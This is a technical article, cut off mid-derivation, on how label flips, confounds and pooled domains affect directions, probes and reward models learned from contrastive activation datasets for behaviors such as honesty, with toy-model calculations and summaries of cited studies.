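# Do Noisy or Mixed Contrastive Datasets Yield More General Behavioral Representations?

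## Contrastive datasets, learned directions and what counts as general

A contrastive dataset is a set of texts that show some behavior, such as honesty or power-seeking, matched with texts that do not. Researchers run both kinds of text through a language model, compare the model's internal activations, and treat the difference as the model's representation of the behavior. They can then use that representation to detect the behavior in new text, or add it to the activations to bring the behavior out. Clean data make the comparison easy, but may yield a representation that works only on equally clean data.

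Suppose a team wants to find an honesty direction and can collect 500 pairs of examples. It could write them all from one template, as *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) did. In that template, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the reply is a true statement. The two halves of a pair differ only in that instruction. The team could instead gather 500 pairs from varied sources, such as sales role-plays, flattering answers to exam questions and faked trading reports. Some of those pairs would be mislabeled, and some would have little to do with honesty. The team wants the direction to work on lies it has not thought of yet. Would the mixed collection be better for that, and if so, would the mislabeled and irrelevant pairs be part of the reason, or would it be better despite them?

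### From pairs of texts to a direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers called an activation, which has several thousand entries in a large model. The methods below all rest on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that many features people can name correspond roughly to directions in activation space, and that the distance along a direction gives the feature's strength (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Braun considers the strong form of the hypothesis, that nearly every feature works this way, almost certainly false for current architectures. The weak form, that many features do, is enough to start using these methods.

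Write $h_i^+$ for the activation of the positive example in pair $i$, $h_i^-$ for the negative one, and $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for their difference. With $N$ pairs, the simplest direction is the mean difference:

$$v_{\text{MD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

$v_{\text{MD}}$ is mainly used for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. The formula doesn't depend on how the texts are paired, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, but matched pairs still help by cancelling whatever the two texts share. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that $v_{\text{MD}}$ is the constant shift that brings negative activations closest to their positive partners in mean squared distance. The theorem covers only the distribution that the pairs came from.

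Zou and colleagues mostly use principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance. They feed it the pair differences with alternating signs:

$$v_{\text{PC}} = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(u^\top \tilde d_i\right)^2, \qquad \tilde d_i = (-1)^i d_i$$

This method suits cases with few labels, because labels are used only to decide which end of the direction is "honest", and 5 to 128 examples are typically enough. The alternating signs are needed because principal component analysis first subtracts the mean, and without the flips the mean is the signal. With the flips, the sum that the method maximizes equals $N$ times the total of $(u^\top v_{\text{MD}})^2$ and the variance of the differences along $u$. The method therefore finds a direction close to the mean difference when the pairs agree with one another, and shifts toward some nuisance feature when they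 do not. Im and Li write the method without the flips, and note that it then has no answer if every difference is the same vector. In their steering tests on seven behaviors, the mean difference had the best accuracy every time, such as 80% against 32% on self-awareness. If their code follows their formula, some of that gap may come from the missing signs.

Logistic regression works on single examples. With $y_j = \pm 1$ as the label of example $j$, it fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $c$:

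$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \sum_{j} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_j (w^\top h_j + c)}\right) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The result is a linear probe, whose natural use is detection. The term $\lambda\|w\|^2$ is regularization, a penalty on large weights, which some researchers leave out. A direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at changing the model's behavior. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why with a case in which a second feature varies independently of truth but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts its direction away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that feature. Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations inside LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, to make it treat false statements as true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident in the false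 statements as it is in true ones. Directions learned from statements about cities scored 0.77 by mean difference and 0.13 by logistic regression, although the two methods classified the test statements about equally well. Zou and colleagues likewise found that logistic regression detected the concept of utility most accurately but barely changed behavior.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyzes the problem using ordinary least squares, a simpler relative of logistic regression, one principal direction at a time. Least squares weights each direction by its covariance with the label divided by the variance along it. A direction along which activations vary little can therefore get a large weight if that small variation tracks the label.

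The remaining learner is the reward model, which developers use to score a chatbot's candidate responses during training. For a prompt $x_i$ with a preferred response $p_i$ and a rejected one $q_i$, it minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(r_\theta(x_i, p_i) - r_\theta(x_i, q_i)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $r_\theta$ is the score and $\theta$ stands for all the model's trainable parameters. If the score is linear in a fixed activation, $r = w^\top h$, this is just logistic regression on the differences $d_i$ with no offset. A full reward model can also reshape the activations as it trains, so results about probes carry over to it only in part.

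### What "noisy" and "mixed" run together

People use "noisy" and "mixed" for at least five different things. In the honesty dataset, for example, most prompts contain the instruction "be honest" or "be dishonest".

| Impurity | Example | State of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Random junk | Two scraps of a cookie notice form a pair, one marked honest and one dishonest. | Meaningless |
| Label flip | A seller lies about a car's mileage, and a clerical slip marks the text honest. | Wrong |
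| Off-target example | The "dishonest" text is rude, but every statement in it is true. | Right for some other behavior |
| Pooled domains | Pairs about insider trading sit beside pairs about medical advice and board games. | Right |
| Counterexample | A character under instructions to be honest lies anyway, and the label says dishonest. | Right |

Junk, flips and off-target examples are mistakes, but a dataset can be heavily pooled and have many counterexamples without a single bad label. Counterexamples matter because of confounds, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but aren't the concept itself. Here the confound is the wording of the instruction, and a counterexample is a case where going by the wording would give the wrong label.

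Data pooled from many sources usually contains all five ingredients. If the team trains on it and gets a better direction than the template gave, it does not know which ingredient helped, and it may wrongly conclude that errors are useful and start adding them on purpose. Cleaning the data carries the opposite risk. A script that discards every example its first probe gets wrong does not distinguish flipped labels from counterexamples, so it can delete the team's most informative data.

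### Measuring generality

Generality here means how well a direction, probe or reward model works on kinds of data it was not trained on. For detection, the usual test trains on some domains and scores on others, and the usual score is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\!\left(w^\top h^+ > w^\top h^-\right)$$

An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, which is convenient for research. But it can somewhat overstate how well a probe works in practice, because a probe can rank examples from a new domain well even when all their scores fall on the same side of the old threshold.

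Steering needs a different yardstick. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, give the model two-option questions and record how much more strongly it favors the option that shows the behavior. They repeat this while adding the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a line, and call its slope the steerability. For transfer from setting A to setting B they use a ratio:

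$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{slope in B with the vector from A}}{\text{slope in B with B's own vector}}$$

Across 40 datasets, average steerability under changed prompts correlated well with average steerability under the original ones (0.89 for one model, 0.69 for the other). But these averages hid variation between inputs, and on several datasets the vector pushed nearly half the inputs the wrong way. The changed prompts also only added an instruction to the same questions, which is a milder test than a new domain.

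Which of two directions is more general can depend on whether they are used for detection or steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found truth directions that classified statements well in every domain tested. Steering along these directions slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along domain-specific directions improved them. The angle between two directions does not show how general they are either. Braun trained steering vectors for the same behaviors with seven prompt formats and got visibly different directions that performed about equally well.

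Researchers most often support a direction with a high score on held-out examples from the same dataset, but this is weak evidence that the direction is general. The honesty direction of Zou and colleagues separated held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. Those examples came from the same template, however, so a direction that represented only "the prompt contains the word *dishonest*" would have separated them too. Zou and colleagues also read the model's activations in stories where it had a motive to lie but no instruction to. The readings rose where they should have, but these were worked examples with no error rate.

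Testing on a random held-out fifth of a dataset guards against memorization of individual examples but not against a confound, because the held-out examples contain the confound too. Marks and Tegmark measured one such confound, the probability a model assigns to the text. In their statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", this probability has a correlation of 0.85 with truth. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes they trained on probable and improbable text that stated no facts did well on some truth datasets but worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

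In Ying and colleagues' experiments, every probe scored above 0.95 on the domain it was trained on, but some did much worse on other domains. Probes for five kinds of plain truth, from definitions to ethics, transferred to one another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on a dataset where users expect falsehoods scored about 0.28 on plain truth. The labels account for much of this inversion, since that dataset counts a true statement as the lie for going against what the user asked for.

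Same-dataset scores also reach the maximum too easily. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) trained probes on 400 examples with activations of 2,048 to 2,560 numbers, so each probe had more weights than training examples. Logistic regression reached a held-out AUROC of exactly 1.0 in 67% of cases, and the mean difference did so in 17%. Scores can't be used for ranking when most of them are at the maximum. On the hard cases, logistic regression found information that the mean difference missed, so the mean difference's advantage in steering does not make it the better detector.

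### A toy model

A small model makes the trouble with confounds exact. Let the activation of an example be

$$h = y\,a\,t + z\,b\,s + \text{noise}$$

Here $y = \pm 1$ is the label, and both values are equally common. The concept has direction $t$ and strength $a$. The confound $z = \pm 1$ has direction $s$ and strength $b$, and it equals $y$ with probability $\gamma$. We assume that $t$ and $s$ are orthogonal unit vectors and that the noise has mean zero for either label.

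Among positive examples, $z$ is $+1$ with probability $\gamma$ and $-1$ with probability $1-\gamma$, so its average is $2\gamma - 1$. Among negative examples the average is $-(2\gamma - 1)$. The two mean activations are therefore $a\,t + (2\gamma-1)\,b\,s$ and its exact opposite, and subtracting gives

$$v_{\text{MD}} = 2\left[a\,t + (2\gamma-1)\,b\,s\right] \;\propto\; a\,t + (2\gamma-1)\,b\,s$$

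With $a = b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $t + 0.8\,s$, about 39 degrees away from the concept. Steering with it shifts the confound by 0.8 units for every unit of honesty. This value of $\gamma$ is plausible, since it gives a correlation between $y$ and $z$ of $2\gamma - 1 = 0.8$, slightly below the 0.85 that Marks and Tegmark measured for text probability in their city statements.

We now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction and classify by the sign of the score. The table also includes $t + 0.33\,s$, which comes from multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the direction given by this calculation when data is unlimited and both classes have equal spread. In the toy model, the two directions match only approximately.

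| Direction | Same dataset ($\gamma = 0.9$) | Confound unrelated to label ($\gamma = 0.5$) | Confound reversed ($\gamma = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept alone, $t$ | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Mean difference, $t + 0.8\,s$ | 96.0% | 81.0% | 62.3% |
| Covariance-corrected, $t + 0.33\,s$ | 98.5% | 94.7% | 89.9% |

On the data it came from, the mean difference scores within two points of the true concept, so nobody would notice a problem. Where the confound reverses, it does not do much better than chance. With a stronger confound it would do worse than chance, because the ranking inverts once $(2\gamma-1)\,b^2$ exceeds $a^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this happens when $b$ is more than about 1.12 times $a$.

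The covariance-corrected direction has the best same-dataset score, better even than the pure concept, because a confound that matches the label nine times in ten helps predict it as long as the test data share that confound. A team that picks its direction by held-out accuracy on one dataset will therefore pick one that includes some of the confound. More data of the same kind will not help, since 5,000 pairs from the template have the same $\gamma$ as 500.

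## What wrong labels do to a direction

More data from the same template cannot remove a confound. Adding wrong labels at random makes the confound agree with the label less often, but it does the same to the concept. In the toy model, the confound agrees with the label 90% of the time and the concept always does. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, these rates fall to 74% and 80%. The effect on the direction depends on how the two losses compare, which varies with the method.

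### The mean difference

Suppose each pair has its labels swapped with probability ε, whatever the texts contain. A swap turns the difference $d_i$ into $-d_i$. If $\mu$ is the expected difference for clean pairs, the expected difference for the noisy dataset is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu + \varepsilon\,(-\mu) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mu$$

In the toy model, $\mu = 2[a\,t + (2\gamma-1)\,b\,s]$, so the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ multiplies both the concept and the confound. At any flip rate below one half, the vector gets shorter, which rescaling can undo, but stays 39 degrees away from the concept. The angle also stays the same if annotators miss lies more often than they invent them, because each labeled group is still a mixture of the same two true groups, and the difference between the group averages is still a multiple of $\mu$. Random flips therefore do not make a mean-difference direction more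 general.

They do make the direction harder to estimate. Take 500 pairs with ε = 0.2. The 100 wrong pairs cancel 100 right ones, which leaves 300 pairs' worth of signal. The random variation of all 500 pairs remains, because swapping a pair does nothing to reduce it. For clean data the squared ratio of signal to noise grows in proportion to the number of pairs, and here it equals that of $300^2/500 = 180$ clean pairs. In general,

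$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

Deleting the 100 wrong pairs would have left 400 good ones, so a wrong pair costs a good deal more than a missing one.

The table below converts this into angles, assuming that the variation between pairs, summed over all directions other than $\mu$, is 50 times the squared length of $\mu$. The squared tangent of the typical error angle is then about $50/n_{\text{eff}}$.

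| Flip rate ε | Expected length of the vector | Clean pairs that 500 noisy ones are worth | Typical angle from $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 | 18° |
| 0.1 | 80% | 320 | 22° |
| 0.2 | 60% | 180 | 28° |
| 0.3 | 40% | 80 | 38° |
| 0.4 | 20% | 20 | 58° |

With 5,000 pairs and ε = 0.2, the angle from $\mu$ falls to about 9 degrees, but $\mu$ itself contains the confound.

How much this loss matters depends on how much data a team starts with. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from very few positive examples. When they had 1 to 10 real examples, doubling the number with examples written by a language model raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. A flip rate of 0.15 halves the effective sample, so it should lower AUROC by a similar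 amount at that size. Extra data helps less as the dataset grows. Using 1,750 negative examples improved their spam probes by 0.045 when they had 1 to 10 positives, but made no difference when they had 50 to 150.

A probe may classify well even when its direction is mostly noise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) warns of this risk for its own probes, each trained on 32 pairs of 2,048-dimensional activations. It proposes resampling the pairs 200 times, retraining the probe each time, and counting the direction as stable if the average cosine between the retrained directions and the original exceeds 0.8, which corresponds to 37 degrees. This check would detect the damage in the lower rows of the table but not a confound, because a confound is as stable under resampling as the concept.

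### Principal components and the order of the pairs

Principal component analysis behaves differently because it is based on variance. If it does not subtract the mean first, flipped labels don't change the axis it finds, since $d_i d_i^\top$ is the same for $d_i$ and $-d_i$. The labels then determine only the sign of the axis, and a majority vote can get the sign right even when many labels are wrong. With 50 labels and ε = 0.3, the chance that more than half are wrong is about one in a thousand.

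With the usual subtraction of the mean, though, flips matter a great deal. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the clean differences. Whatever the signs, the average of $d_i d_i^\top$ is $\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$. Centering subtracts the outer product of the mean with itself, which is $(1-2\varepsilon)^2\mu\mu^\top$. What remains is

$$\Sigma + \left[1-(1-2\varepsilon)^2\right]\mu\mu^\top = \Sigma + 4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu\mu^\top$$

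When the pairs are clean and all list the positive example first, the second term is zero and the shift between honest and dishonest text disappears. Flipped labels restore 36% of the term at ε = 0.1, 64% at ε = 0.2 and all of it at ε = 0.5.

Wrong labels can improve a direction, as the toy model illustrates. We keep $a = b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the confound vary independently in the two texts of a pair. With clean pairs, the first component is the confound itself, 90 degrees from the concept, because only the confound and noise vary from pair to pair. Flipping labels reduces the angle to 55 degrees at ε = 0.05, 44 at ε = 0.2, and 42 at ε = 0.5. But the flips only offset the damage done by centering, and the angle never falls below the 39 degrees that the mean difference gives on the same pairs without flips.

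Two further results from Im and Li suggest that the missing sign changes did hurt principal components in this way. When they plotted activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one principal component analysis had found. When they ran the analysis on the raw activations, with no pairing or labels, the average probability of the target answer was within half a percentage point of the paired version's on all seven behaviors. For corrigibility, both came to about 64%, against 86% for the mean difference. Pairing made almost no difference, as one would expect if centering had removed the shift.

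Besides alternating the signs, Zou and colleagues recommend shuffling the stimuli pairs before subtracting, "to enhance generalizability", because this increases the variance that the components capture. The shuffle has the same effect as a 50% flip rate. It must swap the texts within pairs, since reordering whole pairs would leave the covariance unchanged. They also report that random pairs of unlabeled texts work. This is consistent with the same explanation, because half of such pairs have the same label on both sides and contribute only noise, while the other half have random signs, so half of $\mu\mu^\top$ remains. None of these effects requires the direction to work better on new kinds of data.

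It is easy to leave out the shuffle when reusing the method. An adapted copy of their code, panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), subtracts the training mean, runs the analysis and then picks the sign from the labels. It does not randomize the order, so whoever prepares the pairs must do that beforehand. Always putting the honest text first would produce a worse direction than mixing the order.

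### Logistic regression

A label that flips with probability ε behaves exactly like one that a coin toss replaces with probability 2ε, since half the tosses come out right anyway. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, use this to rewrite the expected training loss. If $L(w)$ is the loss on clean labels and $R(w)$ the loss when every label is a coin toss, the expected loss on flipped labels is

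$$(1-2\varepsilon)\left[L(w) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,R(w)\right]$$

$R(w)$ is smallest when every score is zero, because confident predictions about a coin toss can only increase the loss. Flips therefore penalize confident predictions, with a strength of 0.67 at ε = 0.2, and shrink the weights. They also pull the predicted probabilities toward one half. In the notation of *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), a text whose true chance of being positive is $u$ gets a positive label with probability $(1-2\varepsilon)u + \varepsilon$. At ε = 0.2, a probe that should have predicted 99% without flips should predict only 79%. The flips don't change the ranking of texts or the point where the probability crosses one half.

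The shrinkage doesn't change the direction's angle if the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance and data is unlimited. If we rescale the space so that the noise is equally large in all directions, everything perpendicular to the shift between the classes is pure noise, unrelated to the label or to the useful part of the score. Putting weight on it would only add random variation to the scores, which raises the average loss for a convex loss such as the logistic one. The best weight vector therefore lies along the shift, with or without flips.

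Activations that contain a confound do not meet this condition. In the toy model, wrong labels tilt the direction slightly further toward the confound, the opposite of what advocates of noisy data would hope for. We solved for the best logistic weights numerically, with unlimited data and the same settings as before. On clean labels, the weight on the concept is about 7.8 and the direction is $t + 0.23\,s$. At ε = 0.2, the weight falls to about 1.0 and the direction becomes $t + 0.31\,s$. Accuracy on data where the confound is reversed drops from 93% to 91%. Badly scored examples have the most influence on logistic regression, and on clean data many of these are counterexamples, which push the weights away from the confound. When a fifth of all labels are wrong, badly scored examples occur throughout the data, so the counterexamples have much less influence.

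All of this assumes many more examples than dimensions. Lee and Barber's main theorem requires a flip rate of at least a constant times $d \log n / n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of examples. The rate must also be below one half, so $n$ has to be far larger than $d$. Activation probes usually have too few examples for this, and a linear probe can then fit nearly any labeling of its training set. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case, a probe for detecting malicious instructions in what a computer-using agent sees, with 107,520 numbers per example. When trained on shuffled labels, the probe still reached an AUROC of 1.000 on its training data, but scored 0.492 on real test labels.

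In that regime, the formula for the expected loss no longer describes what the probe learns, because the weights can fit the particular labels that flipped. Without regularization, the weights grow instead of shrinking, since more confidence always lowers the loss on a perfectly separated training set. Stopping early helps. Im and Li show that the first gradient step from zero weights points exactly along the mean difference, so a probe near the start of training is as insensitive to flips as the mean difference is. Longer training then changes the direction to fit individual wrong labels.

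### Probes trained on flipped labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets on subjects from grammar to news headlines. They trained probes on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 examples per dataset. In the label-noise experiment, they flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels, in eleven steps, and kept the test labels clean. To test whether a sparse autoencoder would help, they compared plain logistic regression with a probe restricted to 128 of the autoencoder's features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a small set of active features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. On average, the restricted probe did no better than logistic regression at any flip rate, even though it has fewer ways to fit an error.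 Repeating the experiment on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result.

Clean test labels are essential in such an experiment. If a fraction ε of the test labels is wrong at random and the classes are balanced, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.74 when ε = 0.2. Unbalanced classes make the compression worse. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026), random 20% flips in the evaluation labels took one AUROC on the safety benchmark XSTest from 0.592 to 0.526. Noisy validation labels have the same effect on the choice between probes: the better probe still tends to win, but by a smaller margin that chance can more easily overturn. Kantamneni and colleagues fixed the two probes in advance for this reason.

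When so many labels are flipped that they carry no information, theory predicts that a probe trained on them will perform at chance, and one experiment found roughly that. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 for probes that judge whether medical answers are correct. Shuffling the training labels lowered the average over all layers to 0.488. The best single layer still reached 0.622 in one case, which shows how much picking the best of many layers afterwards can raise a score.

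The high tolerance for wrong labels seen in image classification does not carry over to contrastive datasets, which have only two classes. *LiLAW* (2025) reports that accuracy on a task with many classes fell only from about 81% to about 75% when half the training labels were wrong. When errors are spread over many classes, the right label remains the most common one. Flipping half the labels in a two-class dataset makes both labels equally common within each class, so there is nothing left to learn from them.

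Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on shifted data, such as prompts translated into another language, but they trained those probes on clean labels. Their experiments therefore do not directly test whether flipping labels changes how well a probe transfers.

### Errors that depend on the text

Real annotators make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others, and then the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ no longer multiplies every term in the mean difference. Suppose that in the toy model the annotator sometimes relies on the instruction "be honest" and labels half the counterexamples by it, which makes 5% of all labels wrong. The concept and the confound now both have a correlation of 0.9 with the label, so the direction of the mean difference moves from $t + 0.8\,s$ to $t + s$, and its angle from $t$ grows from 39 to 45 degrees. If the annotator gets every counterexample wrong, 10%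 of labels are wrong and the angle is 51 degrees, whereas random flips at the same rate would have left it at 39.

Label errors that depend on the text are not always harmful. Errors often cluster around borderline cases, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* gives an example in which a plane perfectly separates the true labels and errors become less likely with distance from it. If the error rate falls in the right way, from one half at the plane toward zero far away, the corruption makes the labels follow a logistic regression model exactly, without moving the dividing plane.

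A language model's own labeling mistakes can do less damage than random ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares labels that a model produced itself with true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Llama models that saw the labeled examples in their prompt did substantially better with the model-made labels on every benchmark tested. The suggested reason is that those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. The experiment used prompting, not probing, but it shows that how useful a dataset is depends on more than its error rate.

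CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, contains natural labeling errors. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labeled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. They then trained a logistic regression probe on the original labels and tested it against the majority verdicts. The probe agreed with the verdicts about as often as the original labels did. If the errors had been random and the task easy, it should have done better than its labels, since random errors average out. On the mislabeled sentences, it did considerably worse than a classifier trained on the same labels but using a single sparse feature. I think many of the errors follow a pattern and the larger probe learned it. The 25% may be too high, because native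 speakers who re-annotated CoLA disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

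## When label noise acts as a regularizer

The wrong labels considered so far are fixed in the dataset, so a probe trained for a hundred passes is trained on the same errors every time. Research on neural networks has also studied fresh label noise, in which the dataset stays clean and the training code flips labels anew at every step. Networks trained this way often do better on test data than networks trained on clean labels, and theorems explain why for simple networks. This is the best argument for adding errors on purpose, but most of it does not carry over to mean differences or linear probes.

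### The drift toward flat solutions

A large network can usually fit its training set perfectly in many different ways. With clean labels, training stops at the first perfect fit it reaches, because the gradient there is zero for every example. Fresh noise keeps the weights moving. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, worked out where they go under squared loss. If $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$, the weights settle at a perfect fit only if it is a local minimum, among perfect fits, of

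$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)\right\|^2$$

This quantity is small when slight changes to the weights barely change the outputs. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Five random starts without noise gave five quite different curves, while ten random starts with noise all gave simple curves close to straight lines between points. The networks fit the points first, and their curves became simple later, over a much longer period in which training moved among the perfect fits.

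*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extended this local result to the whole course of training. Training with label noise approaches a stationary point of $L + \lambda R$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\lambda = \eta\sigma^2/B$ for learning rate $\eta$, noise size $\sigma$ and batch size $B$. For small learning rates, $R$ is a quarter of the trace of $\nabla^2 L$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The trace adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions, and at a perfect fit it equals the quantity in Blanc and colleagues' theorem. Solutions with a small trace are called flat.

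The factor of a quarter comes from the fluctuations. Near a perfect fit, the noise makes the weights fluctuate by a random amount $\xi$ with covariance of about $\frac{\lambda}{2}I$, in the directions that affect the outputs. The average loss over these fluctuations is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta+\xi)\right] \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 L \cdot \tfrac{\lambda}{2} I\right) = L(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L$$

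Training follows the slope of this average, which leads toward lower curvature.

Damian and colleagues tested the effect on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They started from weights that fit every training image but classified only 48% of test images correctly, because the network had first memorized random labels. Ordinary training would have left the network at those weights. When they trained with fresh random flips of 20% of the labels, test accuracy rose to within 1% of what normal training reaches from a random start.

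But flatness is a weak explanation of why this helps. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = abx$ with $a = b = 1$. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves every output the same but raises the trace from $2x^2$ to about $100x^2$. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) raises this objection to the usual measures of flatness and proposes a measure that this rescaling does not change.

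*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the claim that noise always leads to flat solutions. In a deep linear network that the paper solves exactly, label noise leads to a flat solution only if it is equally strong across all outputs. Otherwise, training can end at a very sharp solution. A probe or reward model has a single output and so always meets this condition, which makes this objection less important here than the first one.

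### Two models that can be solved by hand

Whether there is any drift depends on how the weights enter the model. Take two training examples with three features each, $x_1 = (1, 1, -1)$ and $x_2 = (1, -1, 1)$, both with target 1. The weights $(1, c, c)$ fit both examples for every $c$. Suppose only the first feature matters, so the correct value is $c = 0$.

In a plain linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w^\top x - y)^2$. The second-derivative matrix of the loss is the average of $xx^\top$, which does not depend on $w$. Its trace is 3 for every choice of weights, so no solution is flatter than another. Each update is a multiple of $x_1$ or $x_2$, which are both at right angles to $(0, 1, 1)$, so training never changes $w_2 + w_3$. If that sum starts at 2, training ends at $c = 1$ with or without noise.

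Now let each weight be a square, $w_j = u_j^2$, and train the $u_j$. The derivative of the output with respect to $u_j$ is $2u_jx_j$, so at a perfect fit the trace is

$$4\,(w_1 + w_2 + w_3) = 4\,(1 + 2c)$$

This is 12 at $c = 1$ and 4 at $c = 0$, and the drift leads to the right answer. Each noisy update multiplies $u_j$ by a random factor near 1, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value. The data keep pulling $w_1$ back to 1, but nothing pulls $c$ back, so $c$ shrinks toward 0. In larger problems, a penalty on the sum of nonnegative weights favors solutions in which most weights are zero.

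*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved this for the squared model with many more features than examples. If only $r$ of the true weights are nonzero, label noise with a suitable learning-rate schedule recovers them from roughly $r^2$ examples, even when the weights start out very large. Random noise added to the weights does not recover them, because its size does not depend on the weights. The researchers saw a similar contrast in VGG-19, another image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Training with large batches had reduced its accuracy. Label noise improved accuracy by around 15%, which made up the loss, while the best-tuned random noise on the weights improved it by around 2%. They also remark that the effect would not appear in linear regression.

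### Fresh flips and memorized detail

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han et al., 2025) studies classification with flipped labels, which is closer to the problem of contrastive data. Each example has a signal part, $y\mu$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $\mu$ is a fixed vector, and a noise part, $\xi_i$, which is Gaussian, drawn separately for each example and orthogonal to $\mu$. In the honesty dataset, $\mu$ would be honesty, and $\xi_i$ would be whatever is peculiar to one text, such as its names and subject.

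The signal-to-noise ratio is $\|\mu\|/(\sigma_p\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma_p$ the noise's standard deviation in each. The theorems cover ratios below about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. With 400 examples, the noise part is then at least about 20 times as long as the signal. The network has one trained layer, whose neurons output the square of any positive input and zero otherwise, and a fixed output layer. Each training step goes as follows:

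1. For every example, draw $\epsilon_i = -1$ with probability $p$ and $\epsilon_i = 1$ otherwise.
2. Compute the logistic loss as if the labels were $\epsilon_i y_i$.
3. Take one gradient step on the whole dataset, then discard the flips.

Without label flips, the training loss gets arbitrarily close to zero, but the test error stays at 24% or more. Flipping labels keeps the training loss from ever becoming small, but it lowers the test error to at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for some constant $C$, which vanishes when $d$ is much larger than $n^2$.

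To see why, let $\gamma$ measure how much of the signal a neuron has learned and $\rho_i$ how much of example $i$'s noise it has memorized. In simplified form, they change at each step by

$$\Delta\gamma \propto \|\mu\|^2\,\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad \Delta\rho_i \propto \frac{\sigma_p^2 d}{n}\,\rho_i\, g_i$$

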